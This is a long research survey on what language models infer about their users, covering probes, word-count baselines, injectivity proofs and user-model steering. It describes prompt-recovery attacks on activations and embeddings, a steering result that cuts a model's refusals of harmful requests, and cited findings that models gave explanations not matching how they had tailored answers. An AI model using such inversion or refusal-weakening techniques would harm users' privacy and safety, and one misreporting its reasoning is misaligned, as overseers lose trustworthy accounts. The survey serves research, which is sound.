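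By this test, OpenAI is inquiring when it runs its age predictor, but a chatbot that represents the teacher's age while answering her question about stairs does not seem to be. Munch also counts inadvertent violations if the activity could have formed part of an inquiry, as when a man idly points an X-ray device at a neighbor's wall. It is unclear whether the chatbot's computation would qualify, since almost any processing of her message could help someone who wanted to know her age.

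### A thermostat that knows you are home

Critics of the functional view argue that it counts too many things as knowing. For example, a thermostat with a motion sensor turns the heating down when nobody is home. Its state carries information about whether the owner is in, it uses that information to control the heating, and it can be wrong, as when the owner falls asleep in an armchair. So it seems to meet all three of Harding's conditions.

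This is not a problem for Harding, because she wants a deliberately thin notion that applies to components of systems, not to what a whole system thinks. The thermostat has more trouble meeting the standards for belief, because it can't combine its representation of the owner's absence with anything else and uses it for only one thing. The chatbot's representation of the teacher's age is much more like a belief if it affects the timetable, the warnings about falls and the choice of songs for her birthday party, and fits with whatever else the chatbot represents about her.

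This also gives Ian Kerr a partial answer to the question of what the bank's fraud software has that a porch light lacks. The answer fits the chatbot better than the bank's software, which computes one score to make one decision and so is closer to the thermostat. That software may still do a customer more harm than a chatbot with much richer beliefs. Someone concerned mainly with the harm has little reason to wait for philosophers to agree on which system, if either, has beliefs.

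Other critics say that even a sophisticated language model knows nothing, because all it does is predict the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its method. Natural selection favored reproduction rather than truth, but humans track the truth in many areas because it helped them reproduce. Similarly, a model might track facts about the teacher because that improves its predictions. This reply shows only that a model could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have nothing that meets their standards.

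The critics can find more support in the virtue definition. It was the most popular of the five in the survey by Fierro and colleagues, where 62% of philosophers agreed with it. Linda Zagzebski, one of its defenders, describes virtues as properties of *persons*. The version for language models requires truthfulness to be the only motive behind the belief. Developers train chatbots partly to give answers that people rate highly, which may favor flattery over accuracy. A functionalist can repeat the point about goals and methods, but would then have to find a process inside the model that aims at the truth.

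Posner thought a computer could not invade privacy partly because it isn't sentient, and the remaining objection is that it can't know anything for the same reason. Functionalists answer that a state counts as knowledge because of how it arose and what it does. For example, the teacher still knew her husband's name while she was unconscious during her knee operation. A critic can reply that she could consciously recall the name once she woke up, whereas a chatbot may never be conscious of anything. If knowledge requires the capacity for conscious experience, then no chatbot without it could be the machine that understands in Müller's dilemma, however well it answered questions about somebody's diary.

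## Does a successful probe show that the model has the information?

On the functional view, knowledge of a person starts with an internal state that carries information about them. Researchers usually look for such a state with a probe. The best-known results about users come from Chen and colleagues' dashboard, whose probes identified the age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status of a chatbot's users with 94% to 98% accuracy.

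The probe's success doesn't prove that the model had worked out whom it was talking to, because a program that only counts words and letters scores about as well on the same conversations. A mathematical result from 2025 also implies that a model's activations contain everything the user typed, whether or not the model has inferred anything from it.

### Probes for invented users

Chen and colleagues needed conversations labeled with the user's attributes to train their probes. They found no suitable collection, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generate 13,900 conversations. A typical prompt specified that the user was male and that the conversation should reflect this. They then asked GPT-4, a stronger model, to guess each invented user's attributes. Its guesses matched the assigned label in 88% of the conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. The researchers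 gave no figure for education because GPT-4 often couldn't infer it unless the user stated it.

The researchers added the start of a chatbot message, such as "I think the age of this user is", to the end of each conversation and ran it through Llama-2-Chat-13B. They then trained one linear probe for each category on the activations at the last token. Age had four probes, for children, adolescents, adults and older adults, each trained to separate its category from the other three. Training adjusts a probe's 5,120 numbers to make the recorded labels more probable. It also penalizes large values, which makes the probe less likely to fit quirks of the training conversations.

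Chen and colleagues trained probes on 80% of the conversations, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every layer of the model. At the best layer, the probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same test conversations to pick the best layer.

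The added sentence matters more because it prompts the model to name the user's age, so these "reading" probes measure what the model can work out when prompted. Nobody prompted the retired teacher's chatbot this way; it was answering a question about stairs. Chen and colleagues also trained "control" probes, built for steering, on the activations at the end of the user's own message. These probes are closer to her case, and they scored between 91% and 96%.

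Accuracy generally rose from the early layers to the later ones. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Before the first layer, the list of numbers for the final "is" represents only that word, which is the same in every conversation, so a probe can do no better than guess. Information about the user arrives there only as later layers bring it in from earlier in the conversation, so accuracy would rise with depth even if they brought in only the word "pension".

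### Counting words does about as well

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg reanalyzed the same conversations with a classifier that uses neither the activations nor a language model. It counts single words, pairs of neighboring words and sequences of two to four characters, and gives less weight to those that are common across the conversations.

| Attribute | Chance | Word and character counts (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
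|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the interval for the counts, and every control probe scores below the counts. The counts do just as well when they come only from the user's side of the conversation, so the clues are in what the invented users write.

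Garg proposes that researchers read any probe score against two reference points. The floor is how well somebody could predict the property from a simpler set of inputs that the researcher declares in advance, here the word and character counts. The ceiling is how well anybody could predict it from the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe can show that the model has computed something beyond the simple inputs only by scoring within it. The normalized score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

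$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For gender, the floor is 0.92. Nobody knows the true ceiling, so Garg sets it to 1, which leaves headroom of 0.08. The reading probe reaches 0.94, which is 0.02 above the floor, so it recovers about a quarter of the headroom (a score of 0.27 using unrounded figures). If the floor were set at chance, the probe would seem to have recovered 88% of what was possible. The control probe falls just below the floor, so its score is −0.09.

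Even the estimate of a quarter is uncertain. Chen and colleagues tested gender on 480 conversations, so a difference of two percentage points is about ten conversations. The reading probe would have recovered nothing if the true floor were at the top of its interval, 0.94, and 45% if it were at the bottom, 0.89. A ceiling below 1 would raise the score, and the ceiling may well be lower, since some of the invented users may have written nothing that reveals their gender. Garg therefore relies on the direct comparison with the floor rather than the normalized score.

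Garg concludes that the published accuracies establish neither that the model represents its users nor that it doesn't. The conversations were produced under instructions to reflect each attribute, so the answer was already in the text. Similarly, people could get a perfect score on a bird recognition test whether or not they knew anything about birds, if the photographs were captioned with the birds' names.

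When Garg trained the word counter on the GPT-3.5 conversations and tested it on the Llama-2-Chat ones, its accuracy for gender fell to 0.76, apparently because it had relied partly on GPT-3.5's writing habits rather than on clues about the users. Garg gives no figure for the probes on the same test. If their accuracy had stayed near 0.94, that would have been much better evidence of a user model.

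Other researchers have produced that kind of evidence for a different property, whether a statement is true. They trained probes on true and false comparisons of two numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish vocabulary. In Garg's reanalysis, the word counter does no better than chance on this test (0.49), while the published probes reach 0.97, so the probes were using something in the activations other than the wording.

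A comparable test for the teacher's age would need clues that take some knowledge to interpret. For example, a user might mention that her class watched the first moon landing at school. A language model could combine this clue with the date and represent her as over 60, but a word counter couldn't use it if the moon landing never came up in its training conversations.

Real users also reveal less about themselves than invented ones. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) uses two sets of conversations with users whose demographics are recorded. On one set, the model Kimi scored 50.5 when asked directly for the user's age group, below the 52.8 it would have scored by always naming the most common group. Linear probes on two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, generally beat both random guessing and the most common answer, though only in some of the later layers. Both baselines are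 much easier to beat than a classifier that uses word counts.

### When the probe does the work

A probe might also succeed because it has learned the task for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe that labels "dog" a noun may have found where ELMo represents nouns, or it may have recognized the word and memorized its part of speech.

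A probe can score well because the representation contains the information or because the probe has memorized the answers. "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" introduces a way to tell these apart. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept the label the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing about English connects a word with its random label, so a probe can do well on this control task only by memorizing. They called the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence that the representation contains the information, because that probe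 can memorize much more.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline and treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. This is too generous for user attributes, because a control task can detect a probe that memorizes but not a conversation that gives the answer away. The dashboard's probes were linear, the more selective kind in Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment, and the word counter still matched them.

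In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject choosing probes by selectivity. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximizing selectivity favors probes that memorize poorly, even though learning a language takes a lot of memorizing. They recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain.

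How powerful a probe should be depends on its purpose. A simple probe is better for finding out what the model has inferred, because a powerful one might compute the answer itself. But testing whether stored activations are safe calls for the strongest probe available, since an attacker will use one too. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) tests how well probes can predict patients' recorded race from a model's representations of clinical text. It adds a nonlinear probe to account for stronger attackers, and warns that a simple probe's accuracy is no guarantee of how well they would do.

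### Processing adds no information, but it can make it usable

Pimentel and colleagues also make a more basic objection to probing. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, holds that nobody can increase the information in some data about anything else just by computing with it. If $X$ is the user's message, $Z$ is the user's age group and $h$ is the activations that the model computes from the message, then

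$$I(Z;h) \le I(Z;X)$$

This holds even though the model learned in training that people with pensions tend to be old, and seems to add that knowledge to the message. $I$ measures what an ideal observer could learn if they already knew how every possible message relates to age, so the model's knowledge gives that observer no new information.

The activations contain as much information as the message if no two messages produce the same activations, since the ideal observer could then recover the message from the activations. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that this holds for BERT, a language model from Google. On that assumption, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so no one needs a probe to find out how much. The same argument makes Harding's first condition for representation almost trivial to meet. If the teacher's message carries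 information about her age, so do the activations for it, whatever the model has learned.

Their experiments suggest that simple inputs explain much of what probes find in grammar too. They compared BERT's activations with lists of numbers that represent each word regardless of its context. For parts of speech, the activations carried more information than the lists in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, which depend more on context, the activations carried at most 12% more information than the lists.

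An ideal observer is a poor guide to what anyone can do in practice. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace it with an observer who can use only a limited set of prediction methods, which they call $V$. The usable information in $X$ about $Z$ is

$$I_V(X \to Z) = H_V(Z) - H_V(Z \mid X)$$

Here $H_V(Z)$ is the lowest average uncertainty about $Z$ that any method in $V$ can achieve without access to $X$, and $H_V(Z \mid X)$ is the lowest with access to it. If $V$ includes every possible method, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information.

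For example, suppose that $V$ contains only word counters and the users' messages are encrypted. A word counter can then only guess the users' age groups. After decryption, it might do as well as the 90% accurate probe described earlier, which gained 0.53 bits about each user. Decryption would then have created that much usable information, although an observer with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from the key, because it could break the code without it.

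A language model could do something similar with the sentence about the moon landing. A word counter can't get an age from the sentence, but if the model has worked out the age, a linear probe may be able to read it from the activations. The same kind of simple reader could then get the age from the activations but not from the message. Pimentel and colleagues complained that nobody had properly defined "ease of extraction", though they named Xu and colleagues' theory as a possible exception.

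This is the most useful sense in which a probe can show that a model has information about somebody, but it depends on the reader, which could be an engineer with a linear probe or an attacker with a large network. On the functional view, the most important reader is the rest of the model, and no separate classifier can show how the later layers use the activations.

### Different prompts, different activations

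Pimentel and colleagues made an assumption about BERT that *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves for decoder-only transformers, the usual design for chatbots. In these models, the activations for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The proof shows that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token.

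Many people had expected that transformers would not be invertible, because several of their parts discard information. One part, for example, rescales every list of numbers to the same overall scale, so two lists that differ only in scale come out the same. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that a transformer is not invertible for arbitrary inputs but is still invertible for actual sequences of tokens.

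The proof starts with two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$. Let $\theta$ stand for all the model's weights and $r$ for the activations at the last token. The squared distance between the two results is

$$d(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The prompts collide if the distance $d$ is zero. Every operation in the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so $d$ is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights for which $d$ is not zero.

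Training starts from random weights, and the chance that a random point falls on the curve is zero. There are finitely many prompts up to any given length, so the chance that some pair of them collides is also zero. Training can't cause a collision either, because a training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten a region that has volume onto a set that has none. So with probability one, the trained model has no collisions.

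The theorem assumes that the starting weights come from a continuous distribution, that the model uses only smooth functions, and that training takes a finite number of steps of limited size. Someone could still create a collision deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical lists of numbers.

The proof also treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes in its summary of the proof. Rounding matters for very long prompts. At 16 bits per entry, a list of 5,120 numbers holds at most 81,920 bits. Picking each token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits. Beyond roughly 5,500 tokens, possible prompts outnumber possible lists, so some prompts must share one. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, though, and the limit applies only to the last token's list,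 not to the lists for all the tokens together.

Nobody has found a collision in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, compared the activations of about five billion pairs in each of several models, and found no matches. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts whose activations were closest together, compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found none. Rounding the weights to as few as four bits caused no collisions either. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports none in Llama-3 or Qwen models, even with the activations rounded to eight bits.

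Nikolaou and colleagues see the result as good news for interpretability, because it rules out missing information as the reason a probe fails. But it also makes a probe's success less impressive, because some probe was bound to succeed if the message itself revealed the answer. The proof applies even to an untrained model. A network with random weights has never learned what a pension is, yet its activations for the teacher's message contain everything she wrote, and so everything the message reveals about her age. If containing information were enough for knowledge, the untrained network would know as much about her as the trained chatbot.

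### Getting the text back

The same proof also makes it harder to keep a conversation private. Nikolaou and colleagues turned it into an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the activations at any one layer. Suppose a message begins "My knee". The first token's activations depend only on that token, so an attacker who has the model's weights can run candidates through the model until one produces matching activations, and that one must be "My". The attacker then tries candidates after "My" until the second token's activations match, and continues this way to the end of the message. Each token takes at most one attempt for each word or word piece in the vocabulary.

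The algorithm uses the mismatch between the activations to choose which candidates to try next. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. On Mistral and Llama models with weights rounded to four bits, it recovered every ten-token prompt after trying an average of less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token.

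Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different search method on GPT-2. With enough computing time, it recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly, and SIPIT recovered all the prompts they compared it on. Their method's errors were mostly in common function words, and it recovered words with more content almost perfectly. A reconstruction of the teacher's message might therefore get a "the" wrong but still include the pension and the late husband. They conclude that GPT-2's last-layer activations are as sensitive as the text.

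SIPIT needs the activations at every position. The last token's activations are enough in principle to identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues do not offer an efficient way to recover it from them alone. If a researcher saves only those activations for each conversation, as one would to train a probe, the prompts are much harder to recover. An attacker without the model's weights can't run SIPIT's search, which might matter under the EU court's ruling that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another.

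Providers, however, have the weights, and they often keep the numbers the model computes for each token. OpenAI's prompt cache leaves out the tokens themselves, but that gives little protection from anyone inside the company. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes earlier work in which a provider could recover a user's prompt from the cached values of a single layer. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) says that any system that stores or transmits hidden states like these is handling a "functionally lossless copy of the user's input".

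Nikolaou and colleagues call the activations "the prompt in disguise" and want the law to treat them like the prompt. They note that HmbBfDI's argument about personal data concerns what training leaves in the weights, so it doesn't cover what a model computes during a conversation. Treating activations like the prompt may change little for an ordinary chatbot, since the provider receives the text anyway. It matters more when a phone runs the first layers of a model and sends only the activations to a company's server, on the theory that the message never leaves the phone, or when a company promises to delete conversations but keeps the activations.

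### Text embeddings in a database

Companies also store text embeddings for search, usually one list of numbers for a whole sentence or passage. These lists don't have a separate entry for each token, so SIPIT does not apply to them. Attackers have to train a model to guess the text or the property they want.

In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020), Song and Raghunathan tried to identify who wrote a sentence using only its embedding. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of 10 to 50 labeled sentences per author and had it choose among hundreds of authors. With one family of embeddings, it was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as earlier methods for recognizing an author's style. It also clearly beat a classifier trained on the sentences themselves.

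The dashboard's probes could not win a comparison like the last one. The embedding can't contain more about the author than the sentence does, but it made the information easier to use with few labeled examples. Song and Raghunathan attribute this to the training procedure, which gives similar embeddings to sentences that appear near each other in a book, and neighboring sentences have the same author. Sentences from one novel also share characters and places, so the classifier may sometimes have recognized the book more than the author's style.

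Earlier attacks could recover between 50% and 70% of the words in a sentence from its embedding, but not their order. Later attacks recover whole sentences. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026), Elaasar and Lopes tested one such attack on two commercial services and an older public model. One network makes a first guess at the text from its embedding. A second network computes the embedding of that guess, compares it with the target and revises the wording, up to five times. They trained both networks on millions of short passages from the web.

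They tested 800 texts of each of several kinds, all between 60 and 80 characters long. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, 24.5% of general instructions and 14.4% of Wikipedia passages exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces. With a service from the French company Mistral, it recovered 31.6% of the health-related instructions. A question like the teacher's is about as long as the texts tested. For example, "How soon after knee surgery can I climb the stairs to my flat?" has 62 characters.

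Elaasar and Lopes are careful about what these figures show. The health-related texts were questions and requests containing words such as "surgery" or "symptom", not patients' records, and many may have followed common, easily guessed patterns. The results come from a single training run for each service, and Elaasar and Lopes did not test how well their networks would do without the embedding. This matters most for the looser measures of similarity, on which fluent guesses about common topics might score well. But guessing alone seems unlikely to reproduce nearly half of the questions word for word.

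They also did not measure how often the attack recovered names, numbers or sensitive attributes. A reconstruction that changes "knee" to "hip" counts as a failure, though it still reveals that somebody is asking about an operation. An exact copy of a question about vaccines may reveal nothing about the person who asked it.

Training the attack's networks for the OpenAI service took about 61 hours on five graphics processors, and the attacker must be able to query that service. The attacker can then run the networks on any embedding from the service, including those in a stolen database whose owner deleted the original texts.

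## Does the model act on what it has inferred, and can it say so?

Somebody who reconstructs the retired teacher's message from the model's activations learns what she typed, but still can't tell whether the advice about the stairs would have been different if she had been 40. Using a probe wouldn't show this either, because a probe reads the activations without changing them.

Viegas (2024), who worked on the dashboard, illustrated the problem with the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The probe predicts that the user is wealthy, but it would give the same reading in either of two cases. The model may have inferred that the user is rich and will recommend expensive hotels for that reason, or it may simply associate Rolls-Royces with expensive hotels, with no representation of the user in between.

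Steering can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a researcher shifts the activations toward "low income" and the chatbot then recommends hostels, although the message still mentions the Rolls-Royce. An association between the car and luxury can't explain that recommendation. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues report directions in the activations of several open chatbots that correspond to inferences about gender, age, education and socioeconomic status. They call the analysis "delicate".

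### A user in 128 numbers

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a method for reading and changing what a model infers about its user. They wanted to predict the model's inferences, so they did not need to know who the users were.

The researchers first showed a model a conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including gender, income, education and whether the user meant well, but not age. For each attribute, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each option. They also reworded the questions and reordered the options to average out any bias toward an option's position.

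Next, they ran two copies of the model. The reading copy saw only the conversation. From one of its layers, they took the 4,096 activations at the last token, $h$, and compressed them into 128 numbers:

$$v = Ah$$

The answering copy saw only a question about the user, never the conversation. They added the 128 numbers to its own activations, $h_S$, at the same layer:

$$h_S' = h_S + Bv$$

Training adjusted $A$ and $B$ to bring the answering copy's probabilities as close as possible to those the model had given with the conversation in its context. The model's own weights stayed fixed. The answering copy could therefore get information about the user only through $v$.

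The project used about 58,000 conversations. About 27,000 were real exchanges with chatbots, and the other 31,000 were adversarial prompts, which Holmov and colleagues added because hostile users are rare in ordinary chats. They used 50,000 of the conversations for training.

Compressing the 4,096 activations to 128 numbers made the probes only slightly less accurate. Probes on the 128 numbers predicted the answers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B 77% of the time, compared with 80% for probes on all the activations and 41% for probes on random vectors.

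To change an answer from "male" to "female", the researchers averaged $v$ over conversations with users the model classified as men, did the same for women, and added the difference through $B$. Ordinary steering does the same with the full activations instead of $v$. The researchers then asked the model about the user again and counted how often its answer changed to the intended one. They used the strength that worked best for each method.

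| Model | Steering with the 128 numbers | Ordinary steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because $B$ was trained to produce answers to these same multiple-choice questions and ordinary steering was not. Still, the result shows that the model's later layers respond strongly to information about the user when someone inserts it in the right place.

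It is less clear that the model puts it there itself. Nothing in the training requires $B$ to write to the part of the activations that $A$ reads. Ordinary steering uses the actual difference between the two groups of conversations, and in Llama it did only slightly better than a random vector. The percentages fit two explanations. The difference between the groups may mostly reflect things other than gender, such as what the users were talking about. Or $B$ may change the activations in a way that affects the model but that no conversation produces.

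The strength of the addition matters here too. In Llama, the researchers tried additions from about a sixth of the average activation size to nearly twice the average, and the largest may put the model in a state that no user's message would produce. The training offers some reassurance, since it used vectors from real conversations, and the answering copy matched the model's original answers well above chance. But even those vectors may contain clues from which the answering copy draws the conclusion itself. For the teacher, $v$ might contain something like "late husband" rather than "woman".

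When Holmov and colleagues steered one attribute in Llama, they also changed the model's answers about the other twelve 37% of the time. In one of their examples, lowering the model's estimate of a user's income led it to recommend cheaper travel. If the same change also lowered its estimate of the user's education, the income estimate might not fully explain the recommendation.

Some of this spillover may be reasonable. Income and education are correlated, so a model with coherent beliefs about someone should revise both. Researchers could check whether the side effects match the correlations among actual people. If changing the model's estimate of a user's income also changes its estimate of their continent, and no such correlation justifies the change, the intervention is imprecise.

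Even before any steering, on average 22% to 28% of the reworded or reordered questions produced a different answer from the most common one. If a belief has to stay the same when the question is reworded, many of these answers showed weak beliefs at best.

Holmov and colleagues also found that $v$ was much the same for everyone. When decoded, the average vector described a male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-meaning user, though the probes were confident only about "well-meaning". If a chatbot treats a user as male because of this default, it has not inferred that from what he wrote, even if he is a man.

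### When users announce who they are

Researchers often create training data by having invented users state an attribute outright. Holmov and colleagues tested this practice with messages such as "Hi! I don't have much money", followed by an unrelated task. Probes trained on Llama's activations for these messages scored 0.99 on similar messages but 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. The score weights rare and common categories equally. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on messages that stated the attribute.

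The probes' 0.99 on the announcements is not very impressive. The same four phrasings of each attribute appeared in training and testing, so a program that counts words could probably match it. The fall to 0.43 on natural conversations is a more useful warning, although part of it may come from a change in what counts as correct. There, a probe has to agree with the model's multiple-choice answer, which may be wrong about the user, rather than with what the user said.

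### Refusing the request or the person

The most important result concerns refusals, which the training did not target. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of a standard set of harmful requests. When Holmov and colleagues steered it toward seeing the user as well-meaning, it refused 62% of the same requests. Steering with random vectors of the same size reduced refusals to 87%, and so did steering the model's representation of the user's gender from female to male. Roughly 11 points of the 36-point drop therefore come from disturbing the activations at all, and the other 25 from the particular direction.

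They conclude that the model's decisions depend partly on who it infers the user is. Results from a separate set of 390 prompts also support this, since the position of $v$ along the same direction predicted with 88% accuracy whether the model would refuse.

But the direction may not represent the user's intentions. It was almost the same as the directions for trusting AI, tolerating its errors and being conversational instead of hostile. It may also represent how harmful the request looks, because bad intentions and harmful requests usually occur together in the adversarial prompts. If so, steering would have changed how harmful the request looked to the model, even though the text stayed the same. The gender control can't rule this out, so researchers would need conversations in which well-meaning people ask for dangerous things and malicious people ask for harmless ones.

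### Miso soup, K-pop and a question about race

Outside the laboratory, users steer a model through what they write rather than by adding a vector to its activations, and this steering may work through stereotypes. To study this, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, wrote 14,000 conversations from templates. In some, the simulated user gave no personal details and then asked for advice over six rounds, mentioning foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a particular group. For example, one user's favorite food was miso soup, and another asked where to get beer.

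The researchers then asked three models directly about the user's attributes, for example, "What is my race?" The models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers. The researchers also made requests that depended on an attribute without mentioning it. After a conversation full of stereotypically Asian interests, Llama wrote a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture", with Korean street food and K-pop.

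Probes suggested an even larger gap between what the models inferred and what they would say. On Google's Gemma 2, a probe labeled users Asian in 98.8% of the conversations with Asian stereotypes and 7.4% of those without stereotypes. On Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%.

The story is better evidence than the 98.8%. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on users' introductions, such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old", and probes of this kind did badly on Holmov and colleagues' natural conversations. In conversations with no clues about age, the probes for Llama and Gemma also drifted toward labeling the user a child, though it seems unlikely that either model had inferred this from questions about bread and movies.

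A model that declines to name someone's race isn't lying about it. It may be unsure, or its developer may have trained it to avoid such guesses. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier work by Kantharuban and colleagues that found behavior closer to denial. Models that had tailored their recommendations to a user's identity did not admit it when asked, and tended to give other explanations that did not match what they had done.

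Users who stated their identity were still sometimes stereotyped. When users stated their gender and then discussed interests associated with another, Gemma mentioned the wrong gender in an additional 7.8% to 26.3% of its answers to indirect questions. The researchers could largely correct this by steering the models back toward the group the user had named. As they increased the steering strength, the answers mentioned the group more often, until the answers contained nothing else. Answers at that strength are little evidence of how a model normally treats users.

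Steering toward "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often in their answers to indirect questions. This makes it harder to prove that a model was using an attribute, because Harding's test requires removing the information and seeing whether the answer gets worse. If pushing the teacher's chatbot toward "young" produced a faster timetable, that would show that the chatbot can act on age. To show that it had actually done so, a researcher would have to remove her age from the activations, which steering toward "no information" evidently doesn't do.

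### Judging a model by its answers

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organization Transluce infer a model's beliefs about its user from the help it gives, rather than by asking it directly. If someone asks where to renew a driver's license and the model names an office in Tokyo, its "revealed belief" is that the user lives in Japan. A separate language model classifies these answers.

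Transluce then trained a decoder to find these beliefs in the activations. The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study and learns to take in the original's activations and answer questions such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" Because it answers in ordinary language, it can also handle attributes that were not in its training data.

The team tested the decoder on real conversations with people who had reported their gender in a survey. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder matched the survey 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the model when asked directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, so it predicted how the model would treat people better than it predicted their reported gender. It also matched the revealed belief more often than a linear probe trained on the survey answers did.

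Direct questions worked much worse with the larger Llama-3.1-70B. The decoder matched the gender recorded in the survey 47% of the time, the model's free-form answers 26%, and its multiple-choice answers 6%. Guessing would have done much better than 6%, so the model was probably avoiding the common answers. The decoder's 47% is also poor, so it doesn't show that the model had inferred most people's gender without reporting it.

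*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, December 2025) describes another decoder, which first translates activations into a short list of concepts. The paper reports that this decoder can reveal things models hide or fail to mention, such as secret hints and concepts that researchers have implanted.

The belief a model reveals about a user depends on what it is asked to write. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama for a story about the user, the main character was nearly always a woman, whoever the user was. They found only two requests that worked for revealing the smaller model's beliefs about gender: a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life and an obituary. They found none for other attributes or for the larger model. They also kept only conversations in which the two requests gave the same result, so the 73% describes cases where the model had a fairly settled view.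 In other conversations, the model may have no single belief about the user's gender if it will treat the same person as a woman in a story and as a man in an obituary.

### Two decoders that read alike

Choi and colleagues built two versions of the decoder, one that read a single middle layer and one that read every layer, and they were about equally accurate. The researchers then adjusted the activations until each decoder predicted a different gender or country, and let the model continue from there.

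The model's behavior mostly followed changes in the all-layer decoder's report, but it changed little when the single-layer decoder's report did. Either the single-layer decoder had been reading a trace that the model makes little use of, or the adjustments made its report inaccurate without changing what the model relied on. Either way, good readings were not enough to predict what an intervention would do.

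Another way to find internal states that affect a model's answer is to start from the answer and work backwards. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* does this for individual neurons, scoring each by how much it contributed to the output. One test question asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method picked out 257 neurons, including a few that respond to Texas, a word that does not appear in the question. Suppressing those few made the model name the capitals of other states. The Rolls-Royce example leaves in doubt whether the model takes this kind of intermediate step.

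Choi and colleagues used the method on messages in which users described themselves. In one message, for example, the user said they could not start the day without kimchi stew. The researchers found 14 neurons that pushed the model toward naming France as the user's country, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. As they strengthened the France neurons, the model became more likely to answer "France". The decoder's report changed too, though nobody had trained the decoder on such changes.

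This experiment partly addresses the worry about unnatural states. The researchers set each neuron to between 10% and 90% of nearly the most extreme value it had reached on a large collection of web text, so each stayed within a range that ordinary text produces. But there may be no real message that pushes all 14 French neurons that high at once.

### Treating people differently without mentioning it

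Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether this reasoning shows when a model has taken the user into account. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which gives the model the email address of the user's account. They made up accounts for 280 people: 70 prominent figures in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 other celebrities and 70 ordinary Americans. The tasks had nothing to do with who the user was. In one, Claude chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and then estimated how likely it was to actually act that way.

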